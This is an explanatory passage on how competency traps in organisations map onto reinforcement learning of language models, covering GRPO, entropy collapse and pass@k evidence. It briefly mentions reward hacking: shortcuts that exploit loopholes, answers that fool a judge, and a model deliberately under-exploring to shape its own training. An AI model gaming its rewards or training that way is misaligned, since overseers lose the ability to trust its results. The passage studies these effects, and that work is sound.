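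Hindsight can also make us too sure that the method a learner neglected was better. The best-known case is the keyboard, which Levitt and March gave as an example of a whole society getting stuck. In the 1980s the economic historian Paul David argued that typists had been locked into the standard QWERTY layout even though a rival layout, which August Dvorak patented in the 1930s, was faster. He cited US Navy experiments in which the gains from switching repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

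In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis found that the Navy had not made a like-for-like comparison, and that Dvorak himself may have been involved in the tests. They gave more weight to an experiment that Earle Strong ran for the US government in 1956. Strong retrained ten typists on the Dvorak layout, and they needed more than 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. He then gave them further training while ten QWERTY typists got extra training on their own layout, and the QWERTY typists improved faster. Ten typists in each group are too few to settle the question, but the case for a large Dvorak advantage was much weaker than its fame suggested. If there is no large advantage, the keyboard is an example of a widespread habit that may do little harm.

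### How large and how general is the effect?

Averaging the results of these studies would be meaningless because they measure such different things. In the bee task, hiding the results of avoided options raised the share of people with the inferior rule by 16 percentage points, and a misleading start added another 21. Between one and five in a hundred commuters found a better route because of the strike. More probably had one available, since people were experimenting for two days on a disrupted network and many will have tried the wrong alternative. For firms, the difference between 0.83 in airlines and 0.24 in trucking suggests that the industry matters a great deal, though the airline figure is less reliable because it comes from only 25 airlines.

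The effect appears among students, chess masters, commuters and probably managers, but it isn't inevitable for any of them. It is strongest when the old method works well enough that the learner doesn't suspect a problem, and when the learner sees only the results of its own choices. Most people escaped it when they could see what they would have gained or lost by choosing the bees they avoided, and chess experts avoided it when the familiar move was a blunder.

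There is much less evidence about methods that become better only with practice, which are the ones Levitt and March had in mind. The three-move mate, the full rule about bees and the quicker route to work were all better from the start, so these studies show people failing to find or try a better method, rather than abandoning one because it did worse at first. The new strategies that airlines needed after 1978 presumably did take practice, but nobody measured how much.

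Research on aircraft makers suggests caution in attributing a firm's skill to practice. In the Mack Institute's *Why Firms Should Be Wary of Sticking With What They Know*, Charlotte Ren describes a study of projects launched between 1944 and 2000, which firms developed alone, developed jointly or built under licence. Firms tended to repeat whichever approach suited the abilities they already had. Ren takes this as further evidence of the competency trap, because it narrows what firms try. It also means that good results with a familiar approach partly reflect a sensible choice, and that the same amount of practice with another approach might not have worked as well. Strong's typing experiment did compare further practice on both methods, and the familiar one gave better results.

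## Does reinforcement learning produce the same trap in a model?

Unlike a typist or an airline, a model learns by a rule we can write down, so we can calculate how success with one method affects its chances of adopting another.

### A better action that loses ground

In the simplest case, the policy picks one of a few actions and gets a reward. It holds a number for each action, called a logit, and a formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The standard training rule, the policy gradient, moves the logits in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, write the push on the logit of an action $a$ as

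$$\pi(a)\,\bigl(r(a)-\bar r\bigr)$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the action's probability, $r(a)$ is its reward and $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward over all actions. Training multiplies the push by a learning rate and adds it to the logit.

Suppose a policy takes a familiar action with a reward of 0.7 in 98% of rollouts, a better action with a reward of 1 in one of every 10,000, and an action with no reward in the rest. Its average reward is 0.98 × 0.7 + 0.0001 × 1 = 0.6861.

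| Action | Probability | Reward | Reward minus average | Push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar | 0.98 | 0.7 | +0.0139 | +0.01362 |
| Useless | 0.0199 | 0 | −0.6861 | −0.01365 |
| Better | 0.0001 | 1 | +0.3139 | +0.00003 |

The better action exceeds the average reward by far more than the familiar one does. But the policy takes the familiar action 9,800 times as often, so the familiar action gets about 430 times as much reinforcement. With 256 rollouts per training step, the better action appears about once every 39 steps.

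At first, the better action becomes less likely. Its logit rises a little, but the familiar action's logit rises much more, and the probabilities must add up to 1. With a learning rate of 1, the first step cuts the better action's probability by about 1.3%. This happens because the useless action lowers the average reward, which leaves the familiar action's reward above average. Mei and colleagues derive a condition for three actions, which implies that the better action is sure to be gaining probability only once it is about 1.2 times as likely as the useless one. If every step followed the expected update exactly, reaching that ratio would take hundreds of thousands of steps, and by then the better action's probability would have fallen to about 1.5 in a million.

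A real run learns from samples, so the outcome could change if the better action happened to be sampled early. The example also gives each action its own logit, whereas a language model's behaviours share weights. Still, the example contains the core of the competency trap, because the policy learns most about what it already does, and early on its success with those actions makes the better action rarer.

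### Scoring rollouts within a group

GRPO uses the mean reward of each group of rollouts in place of $\bar r$. If $\mu$ is the mean of the group's $G$ rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes it out, each rollout gets an advantage of

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\mu)^2}$$

If rewards are 1 or 0 and a share $p$ of the group succeeds, then $\mu=p$ and $\sigma^2=p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p)$. A success therefore gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a failure gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$.

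| Successes in a group of 16 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 8 | +1 | −1 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none |

When every rollout earns the same reward, every deviation from the mean is zero and the group provides no learning signal. (Implementations usually add a tiny number to $\sigma$ to avoid dividing zero by zero.) In the three-action example, about 72% of groups of 16 would contain only the familiar action. Those groups wouldn't strengthen that action further, whereas the accountants get faster with the old program every month. But the groups also wouldn't show that a reward of 1 was possible.

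This happens in practice. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that the number of prompts the policy always answered correctly kept growing during training. The developers discarded groups of answers that were all correct or all wrong, and sampled more until the batch was full. When they added this step to their other improvements, the score on AIME 2024, a hard maths exam, rose from 42 to 50.

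When one rollout beats an otherwise tied group, GRPO gives it a large advantage, however small its lead. If fifteen rollouts score 0.7 and one scores 1, the higher one gets an advantage of 3.87. It would get the same advantage with a score of 0.71, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which shrinks in proportion to the lead. Levitt and March thought that a learner was more likely to escape a trap if the alternative was much better. In such a group, GRPO reinforces a slightly better alternative as strongly as a much better one, once the policy samples it.

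GRPO also limits how quickly a strategy can become more likely. To keep training stable, it ignores changes that would raise the probability of a token (a word or piece of a word) by more than a set proportion per batch of rollouts, usually 20%. *DAPO* gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.01, which can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 is effectively unrestricted because its limit of 1.08 is above the maximum probability of 1. If a strategy depends on a single token with a probability of 0.0001, that token needs about 47 increases of 20% to reach one half. Raising the limit to 28%, as *DAPO* did, reduces this to about 35 increases. *DAPO* found that the higher limit also kept the policy's outputs more varied. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise found that the limit on increases makes a policy's choices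 less varied, while the matching limit on decreases makes them more varied.

### The group mean as a target

In GRPO, the group mean works a bit like an aspiration level. A rollout counts as a success if it beats the mean, and the mean rises as the policy improves. The adjustment is immediate because GRPO calculates a new mean from each group.

When people fall short of a target, though, they search for something new. When a rollout scores below its group's average, GRPO makes it less likely, and the freed probability goes to the policy's other behaviours, mostly the most common ones. If every rollout fails, GRPO leaves the policy unchanged, whereas a manager would be most likely to try something else at that point.

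Raising the target wouldn't help either, because subtracting the same number from every reward lowers $r(a)$ and $\bar r$ equally and leaves the average push unchanged. The learner in the earlier worked example left its old method when its target rose from 8 to 10, but a policy doesn't respond that way unless someone builds it to.

### Stalled learning before language models

Researchers had seen versions of this problem in much smaller systems. Mei and colleagues trained a policy to choose among three actions worth 1, 0.9 and 0.1, using exact policy-gradient updates with no sampling noise. In both of their runs, the policy started with a 94% chance of taking the worst action. When it started with a 5% chance of taking the best action and a 1% chance of taking the second-best, it was close to the best policy within 100 updates. When they swapped those two starting probabilities, the policy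 settled on the second-best action and needed more than 7,000 updates to leave it.

Their theory guarantees that this kind of policy eventually reaches the best action, so the trap is temporary, but it can last a very long time. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes constructed problems in which the policy needs exponentially many steps to get within a fixed distance of the best reward. This can happen when the best action's probability is close to zero. A second paper from Mei's group, *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020), called this sensitivity to the starting point the "softmax gravity well" and proposed replacing the softmax with another formula.

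Policies that have several things to learn at once can stall too. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) studied a small learner that had to take a different action in each of two situations. Some of what it learned applied to both, so improving at one made it worse at the other. It often mastered one, then stayed on a long plateau before improving at the other. With eight situations, each plateau tended to last exponentially longer than the one before.

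The plateaus disappeared when Schaul and colleagues showed the learner the right actions, or had it choose actions uniformly at random while it learned. According to their formulas, this is because the strength of the learning signal for a skill with success rate $J$ is proportional to $J(1-J)$ when the learner generates its own data, but to $1-J$ when it is shown the right actions. At a success rate of 1%, showing it the right actions makes the signal 100 times as strong.

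*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a different way to get stuck. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues had a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 data points, then updated its network 100,000 times on them before resuming normal training. The robot still hadn't recovered after almost a million more data points. In a milder version, an agent updated nine times per step did badly, but a fresh agent given the first one's stored experience soon came close to the best possible score.

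The failing agent had therefore already collected the evidence it needed but couldn't learn from it. A competency trap comes from a lack of evidence, so the two problems need different remedies. Nikishin and colleagues treated the learning failure by periodically resetting the last layers of the network while keeping the stored experience, which raised a typical score across 26 Atari games by about a quarter. These agents started from scratch and reused old data heavily. GRPO mostly works from fresh rollouts, so a language model trained with it is less prone to this bias, although repeated updates on one batch carry some of the same risk.

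### The fall in entropy

For language models, most of the research on stalled search concerns entropy, which measures how spread out the policy's choices are:

$$H=-\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\pi(a)$$

Entropy is zero when the policy always picks the same action. Three equally likely actions have an entropy of 1.10, and the policy in the three-action example has about 0.10. A language model makes a choice at every token, so researchers average the entropy over tokens.

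*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a feedback loop. Rewarding successful attempts concentrates the policy on them, a more concentrated policy produces fewer new successes, and training then reinforces an even narrower set of behaviours. If nobody intervenes, the loop ends in entropy collapse.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured the collapse in 11 open models trained on maths and code, with nothing in the training to hold entropy up. The runs lasted 2,400 updates. On average, the first 200 used up 73% of the entropy the models would lose and brought 76% of the performance they would gain. After 800 updates there was little left of either. Performance $R$ closely followed the formula

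$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. By this formula, performance can never exceed $b-a$, its value when entropy reaches zero. If entropy starts at 1, only about 6% of the possible gain is left by the time it reaches 0.1. Cui and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 36 training steps of one model family and predicted its scores over the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point.

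The close fit doesn't prove that lost entropy causes the plateau. Two quantities that both change quickly and then level off will often fit a smooth curve even if neither affects the other. Cui and colleagues also warn that the formula may not be universal, since researchers who used other starting models, or rollouts that the policy didn't generate, saw different patterns. But *ReLaX* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found the same relationship in models that handle images as well as text.

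Interventions provide better evidence. In theory, adding an entropy bonus to the reward should help a lot, and Mei and colleagues proved that it makes a softmax policy converge much faster, though to a slightly different target. But in language models, Cui and colleagues found that small bonuses did almost nothing, a large one made entropy grow out of control, and the one that held entropy steady brought no better results than using no bonus.

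The successful fix was to hold back the updates that caused the collapse. Cui and colleagues show that entropy falls when the actions that do better than average are already likely, and rises when they are rare. A few tokens had far more influence than the rest, with the top 0.02% scoring 5.65 on their measure against an average of 0.003. Limiting the updates from these tokens raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average across seven maths benchmarks from 45.8 to 52.2, but a 7-billion-parameter model gained only two points.

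Later work has narrowed down the cause of entropy collapse without settling it. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes the collapse to tokens with positive advantages, and finds that the models with the worst collapse are also the worst at matching their confidence to their accuracy. *UloRL* (2025) attributes it more specifically to overtraining on tokens that appear in correct answers and that the model already predicts with high confidence. Leaving those tokens out of the updates raised entropy in all three models tested. This is the closest parallel to the accountants, because the harm comes from further practice at something the learner has already mastered.

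Other papers explain the collapse differently. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes it to uncontrolled exploration among a huge number of possible tokens over long answers, and argues for encouraging variety only where it is useful. Zhang and colleagues regard low entropy as a symptom of internal computations that have become rigid, and they got better results by keeping those computations varied. Sampling more randomly seems to delay the collapse but not prevent it, according to earlier work cited in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025).

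Entropy is a crude guide to whether a policy can still find a particular strategy. In the three-action example, the better action contributes less than 1% of the entropy, so the policy could lose that action altogether and its entropy would hardly change. A policy can also have high entropy because it varies its wording while using the same method every time. A more direct check is to count the problems a model can solve at least once in many attempts.

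### Where the analogy holds

Two features of the trap in organisations carry over almost exactly. Practice depends on choice, since training adjusts each action in proportion to how often the policy takes it. The policy also gets no data on options it doesn't choose, like the participants who learned about a bee only by approaching it. None of this requires a motive. It would be a different phenomenon if a model deliberately explored too little in order to influence its own training.

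Methods that need practice are a harder case. Suppose a policy's usual method solves 70% of problems, and it uses a new method in 2% of rollouts. The new method solves 20% now but would solve 90% with practice. If a solved problem earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, the policy's average reward is 0.69. A successful attempt with the new method beats that average by 0.31 and a failed one falls short by 0.69, so training reinforces whatever distinguishes the successful attempts. But the new method earns 0.49 less than the policy's average, so training also makes the policy less likely to choose it. The new method survives only if the policy gets good enough at it before it stops using it.

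The outcome should be different on problems that the usual method never solves. About 6% of groups of 16 on these problems would contain a success with the new method, and if it were the group's only success, it would get the maximum advantage of 3.87. Including such problems in training should therefore reinforce the new method. Luchins's volunteers got a problem like that only after they had settled into the longer method.

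### Where it breaks down

An organisation that changes its methods may have to retrain staff and may lose customers in the meantime, so even a rational manager may decide that the early losses aren't worth it. In reinforcement learning, a rollout with an unusual method uses some computing time, and the other rollouts in the group can still use the familiar one. The policy continues to sample the new method at whatever rate its probabilities give, with no separate decision about whether the early losses are worth it.

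Developers can also repeat the training from the same starting model, whereas a firm can't rerun its history. If each run had an independent 10% chance of finding a strategy, 20 runs would have an 88% chance of finding it at least once. Repeating the training helps much less with a strategy that the starting model almost never produces, since every run begins with the same low probability. Developers would also have to notice the run that found the strategy and want to keep the result.

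Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, makes a bigger difference. An accountant may never have heard of the new program, whereas a language model's pretraining text describes an enormous number of methods, so many of them start with a probability high enough for reward to reinforce. Going by Mei and colleagues' two runs, a starting probability a few percentage points higher can save thousands of updates. But pretraining can also make one method so likely that the others hardly appear. Cui and colleagues suspect that pretraining both gives the policy a strong start and narrows what it will explore.

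### Search by thinking and search by trial

A model can also reason its way to an option it has never tried. *Looking Forward and Looking Backward* (Gavetti and Levinthal, 2000) distinguishes this kind of search from trial and error in organisations. An organisation that searches by trial and error changes what it does and keeps what works, so it usually stays close to current practice. If it instead reasons from its beliefs about which actions lead to which results, it can consider distant options without having to test them first. In the paper's simulations, even crude beliefs that left out much of what determined success helped an organisation choose a promising area, and trial and error then improved on that choice.

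A language model that reasons before it acts can combine the two within a single rollout. Suppose a policy that answers immediately would take some option once in 10,000 attempts. If it reasons first, it might consider the option in 1% of rollouts and take it in half of those. It would then take the option in 0.5% of rollouts, 50 times as often, and reward could start to reinforce it. Estimates of how rare a strategy is should therefore come from rollouts in which the model reasons as it will during training.

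Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolution Reasoner*, used reasoning to get around groups in which every rollout fails. They gave the model the correct answer, asked it to reason towards that answer, and kept only the reasoning that reached it. They then had the model predict each next token of its ordinary attempts with this reasoning as context, and trained the model without the context to match those predictions. Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, scored 41.5% on a set of chemistry questions before training, 73.9% after ten hours of GRPO, and 82.9% after ten hours of the new method instead.

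On biology questions the advantage was mostly speed. After one hour GRPO was still at 30.5% while the new method had reached 55.1%, but after ten hours they were at 68.1% and 69.0%. The experiment shows that a model can often reason to a solution it wasn't finding by itself if it is told what result to reach, but not how often it would think of an unfamiliar strategy without that help.

A model that reasons can still fall into the trap. Training reinforces both the rewarded answer and the reasoning that led to it, so a policy that keeps succeeding in one way may come to consider fewer alternatives. The model may also wrongly conclude that an option won't work and never test it. Or it may seem to look for alternatives while still focusing on the familiar option, as the chess experts did.

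## Can reinforcement learning take a language model beyond what it could already do?

Reward can only strengthen behavior that the model samples, so training might only make a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally. But each update also changes what the model samples next, and over a long run its abilities might grow well beyond those it started with. Researchers have argued since 2025 about which of these happens in language models, and much of the argument depends on a measure called pass@k.

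### What pass@k measures

Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model starts with a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. After training, it solves each of seven problems on 90% of attempts and never solves the other three.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Starting model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 63% |
| 8 | 34% | 70% |
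| 24 | 71% | 70% |
| 128 | 99.9% | 70% |

With a single attempt, the trained model does far better than the starting model. The starting model catches up by the 24th attempt and solves almost every problem with 128, while the trained model never solves more than seven.

Researchers use a large k because a few attempts will usually miss a rare success. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, it will probably fail ten times in a row, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. Reinforcement learning can work on problems like this because successes will eventually appear in rollouts.

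To reduce noise, researchers usually generate $n$ attempts, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, and count the $c$ correct ones. They then calculate the chance that a random selection of $k$ attempts would include a correct one:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With 2 correct answers in 10 attempts, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

A language model gives every possible answer some probability, however small, so it would solve every problem if given an astronomically large number of attempts. "Could already do" therefore has to mean "would do in some feasible number of attempts", and the number chosen affects whether reinforcement learning appears to take the model further.

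### Evidence that training sharpens what is already there

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared open models before and after reinforcement learning. For maths, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, on six benchmarks ranging from school word problems to AIME 2024. They also tested two models trained for programming and one trained for geometry problems with pictures. The largest k, the number of attempts per problem, was 128 on some benchmarks and 1,024 on the hardest.

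The results followed the same pattern as the invented table. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then pulled ahead. On Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about nine percentage points at k = 128.

Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves with GRPO and measured it as training went on. They used 2,000 competition problems for training and another 821 for testing.

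| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Even on the problems it was trained on, the model became four times as reliable but did not solve more of them. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the starting model hadn't, but failed four that the starting model had solved.

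Yue and colleagues concluded from this that current training makes a model better at sampling solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range it can produce. They suspect that pretraining, which gives the policy its strong start, also limits it. Most answers far from those that pretraining favours are nonsense, so training pushes the policy back towards familiar ones. Loss of variety was only part of the explanation, because a gap remained even when the trained model was sampled more randomly to match the starting model's entropy.

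The finding that training added little at a large k is well supported, but the claim that it always narrows the range of problems a model can solve is weaker. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, Reinforce++ scored about half a point higher than the starting model at k = 256 on all three sets of problems. Their claim that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the starting models relies partly on a check, on only two AIME problems, that the starting model assigned a high probability to that reasoning.

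A 7-billion-parameter model trained on a much stronger model's solutions (distillation) scored above its starting model at every k, so model size was apparently not the obstacle.

An average score can hide large changes, since a model may start solving some problems and stop solving others. So in *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared models question by question on maths, science, programming, factual questions and puzzles. They gave both versions of a model the same number of attempts, between 1,024 and 16,384 in the main comparisons.

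| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProRL, 1.5 billion parameters (version 2) | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7 billion | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Some of these changes are due to luck. If two models each have a one in 1,000 chance of solving a question and get 1,000 attempts, exactly one of them will solve it about 47% of the time. But luck alone would produce roughly as many gains as losses, and here losses outnumber gains for every model.

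Most of the improvement came from questions that both the starting model and the trained model could solve. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, the first ProRL model solved 96% of questions on the first attempt and its starting model solved 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, the ProRL model solved 28% with one attempt and the starting model solved 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the ProRL model solved 30% and the starting model 40%.

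Wu and colleagues also trained one starting model in two ways on the same maths data. Supervised training, which has the model imitate written solutions, kept or increased the number of problems it could solve within 256 attempts on all six benchmarks. Reinforcement learning with DAPO reduced that number on four. Further training on maths therefore doesn't necessarily reduce the range of problems a model can solve.

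### Right answers from wrong reasoning

These comparisons are mostly based on final answers, which a model can get right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once. When k is large, pass@k may partly measure how well a model guesses.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. The paper compares Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with DAPO, using a smaller model to check each chain of reasoning several times. On ordinary pass@k, the starting model caught up, as before. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to k = 1,024. The 2025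 exam is the better test because it came out after the starting model's training data ended.

Training here used ordinary rewards for right answers, and DAPO discarded groups of rollouts that all received the same reward. Wen and colleagues explain why such rewards can improve reasoning even when nobody checks it. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 20% of the time, and 30% of rollouts are sound. The average reward is then 0.41, and sound rollouts score 0.49 above it on average, while unsound ones score 0.21 below. Training therefore makes sound reasoning more common, even though unsound rollouts are sometimes rewarded.

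The argument depends on sound reasoning being the more reliable way to earn the reward. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail if a model's biases lead it to right answers. If a loophole let a shortcut earn the reward more often than sound reasoning, the same calculation would favour the shortcut. In their own training run, the model was answering almost all of the easier questions correctly after 180 steps, but many of those correct answers still came with flawed reasoning.

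Guessing doesn't explain everything that Yue and colleagues found. The starting models also caught up on programming problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. Yue and colleagues also read the solutions to the hardest AIME problems that each model had solved. The starting model had at least one sound solution for five of six problems, and the trained model for four of six. That is a tiny sample, but Wen and colleagues' evidence is also limited because it relies on an automated judge that sometimes contradicts itself. Their stricter measure also showed little difference on two easier benchmarks and no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues think Minerva showed no improvement because it has many physics questions and the training covered only maths.

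### Longer training

Training might also have stopped too soon. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA argued this in *ProRL* (2025), short for "prolonged reinforcement learning". They counted an ability as new if the trained model could solve tasks that the starting model did badly on even with many attempts, such as certain logic puzzles. To preserve the training signal, they discarded groups of answers that had all received the same reward and raised GRPO's limit on increases in probability. They also penalised the policy for drifting too far from a saved copy of itself, and periodically replaced that copy with a newer one so that the policy could keep changing.

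*The Invisible Leash?*, which shares four authors with ProRL, found real but limited gains. On three kinds of puzzle, ProRL kept its lead over the base model up to the largest number of attempts. From ProRL's first version to its second, the number of questions that only ProRL solved rose from 36 to 48, and the number that only the base model solved rose from 163 to 175. ProRL's token-level entropy also rose, but its final answers became less varied.

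*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that both sides are right about different stages of training. Early on, the policy exploits strategies it already uses, and the range of problems it can solve narrows. Later it explores, and the range expands. Similarly, the better action in the previous section's three-action example became rarer for a long time before it became more common. Wu and colleagues saw nearly the reverse in a 300-step DAPO run, where the model could solve more problems on two hard benchmarks partway through training but finished below its starting point on both. But 300 steps may be too few to reach the later stage, if there is one.

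### Combining known skills

A strategy can be new even if each part of it is familiar. Yuan, Chen and colleagues tested this with functions that change strings of letters in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025). For example, one function might reverse a string and another might double it, so applying both to "abc" gives "cbacba". They first taught a model the individual functions, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined them. They counted a skill as new if the model solved combinations that it had not seen in training and could not solve before. The data they released on Hugging Face include training problems with one and two functions and test problems with eight.

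The short problems gave the model enough successes to learn from. Suppose a model completes each step of a chain correctly 30% of the time. It will solve 9% of two-step problems, which is enough for reinforcement learning to work, but only about one in 15,000 eight-step problems. If practice on two-step problems raises its success at each step to 90%, it will solve 43% of the eight-step problems without having seen any. The model has learned no new function, but it now often solves problems that it would almost never have solved before.

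Later experiments found that this depends on what the model has learned before reinforcement learning begins. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on chains of three to five arithmetic problems worked only if the model had already seen written solutions to two-part chains. Without them, it brought no improvement, even though the model had the separate skills. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), which used chains of four string functions, accuracy stayed below 3% with reinforcement learning alone. A model that first learned from examples of combined functions started at about 40%, and reinforcement learning raised it to about 50% with half the training budget.

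*Select and Improve* describes its result as in tension with that of Yuan and colleagues. One likely reason for the difference is that Yuan and colleagues included two-function problems in the reinforcement learning, while the other two experiments began with longer chains that the untaught model almost never completed.

Training a model on skills separately usually isn't enough to teach it to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of maths skills, one skill at a time, and most of them failed when a problem needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found that training on combined tasks improved the individual skills, while training on individual skills helped much less with combined tasks.

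Training on combined problems also works for more ordinary maths and with larger models. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined maths problems in pairs, so that solving the second required the answer to the first, and trained models on these pairs. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 69%, compared with 40% after ordinary training. A 30-billion-parameter model averaged 78%, compared with 58%.

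The improvement can also have sources other than longer answers. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The models learned to build expressions with structures they had not seen in training, and they mastered evenly balanced structures before lopsided ones.

### From no successes to nearly all

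*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder test with DELTA, a collection of programming problems. One set comes from *Manufactoria*, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues invented a programming language for the factories, so no model could have seen it in pretraining. The task was to write a program for a factory that accepts a robot only if its tape contains a certain sequence of colours. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model failed all 100 test problems with 128 attempts at each.

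When Sun and colleagues rewarded only complete solutions, the model did not improve, because every rollout in every group failed. They then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. The partial score rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, but the model still produced almost no complete solutions. When they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then suddenly climbed to nearly 100%.

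There was still some signal during the long wait. Each step had 768 rollouts, so even a 0.01% success rate would produce a complete solution about once every 13 steps, and GRPO strongly reinforces a lone success.

A kind of problem counted as new here if the model had no observed success on it at k = 128, which is strong evidence that success was rare but doesn't show that it was impossible. If the model was equally likely to solve each test problem, 12,800 failures are still compatible with a success rate of about one in 4,300. That is about twice the rate at which Lyu and colleagues' model produced answers that could fool its judge. Training can therefore turn a very rare strategy into the usual one if partial credit leads towards it, but many reward hacks don't earn partial credit.

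Partial credit was not enough on a harder set of Manufactoria problems, where the partial score rose a little but the model never produced a complete solution. Practice on easier problems could replace partial credit, but the kind of problem mattered. Practice on matching colour patterns prepared the model for the main task, but practice on similarly difficult problems about treating colours as numbers did not.

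Sun and colleagues also trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. After learning several skills separately, such as handling a moving box or gravity, it solved 60–70% of problems that combined two of them, up from almost none. This is a better result than *OMEGA*'s, perhaps because joining two pieces of code often requires no new idea. The model still solved almost none of the problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as recognising a starting position that makes the ball repeat its path forever.

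### The edge of competence

Much of the disagreement may come from the difficulty of the problems. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested this by controlling all of the models' training data. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then trained them with GRPO on problems of different lengths. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, so lucky guesses at the answer didn't count.

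On problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, the same pattern Yue and colleagues had found. On longer problems, it could raise pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points. The best training problems took 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the pretraining range, and the starting model still solved them occasionally. Zhang and colleagues call this range the edge of competence. Training on these problems also improved results on problems with 15 to 20 operations. To keep the training signal from disappearing, Zhang and colleagues advise choosing problems that the model usually fails on one attempt but solves within many, and choosing again as it improves.

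They also tested whether models could transfer their skills to a new setting, such as from problems about animals in a zoo to problems about teachers in a school. If the new setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skills. If simple two-operation examples from the new setting made up at least 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. Pretraining had to include the basic pieces, but not the long solutions the model eventually produced.

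This explains why studies of familiar maths benchmarks tend to find sharpening, while studies of artificial tasks find larger gains. The disagreement about what counts as new remains, because the starting model by definition sometimes solves problems at the edge of its ability. The gains on longer problems, which the starting model almost never solved, are better evidence that training can extend what a model can do. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* supports this with a different artificial task, in which the trained model solved problems that the starting model rarely solved even with far more attempts.

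### Methods that widen the search

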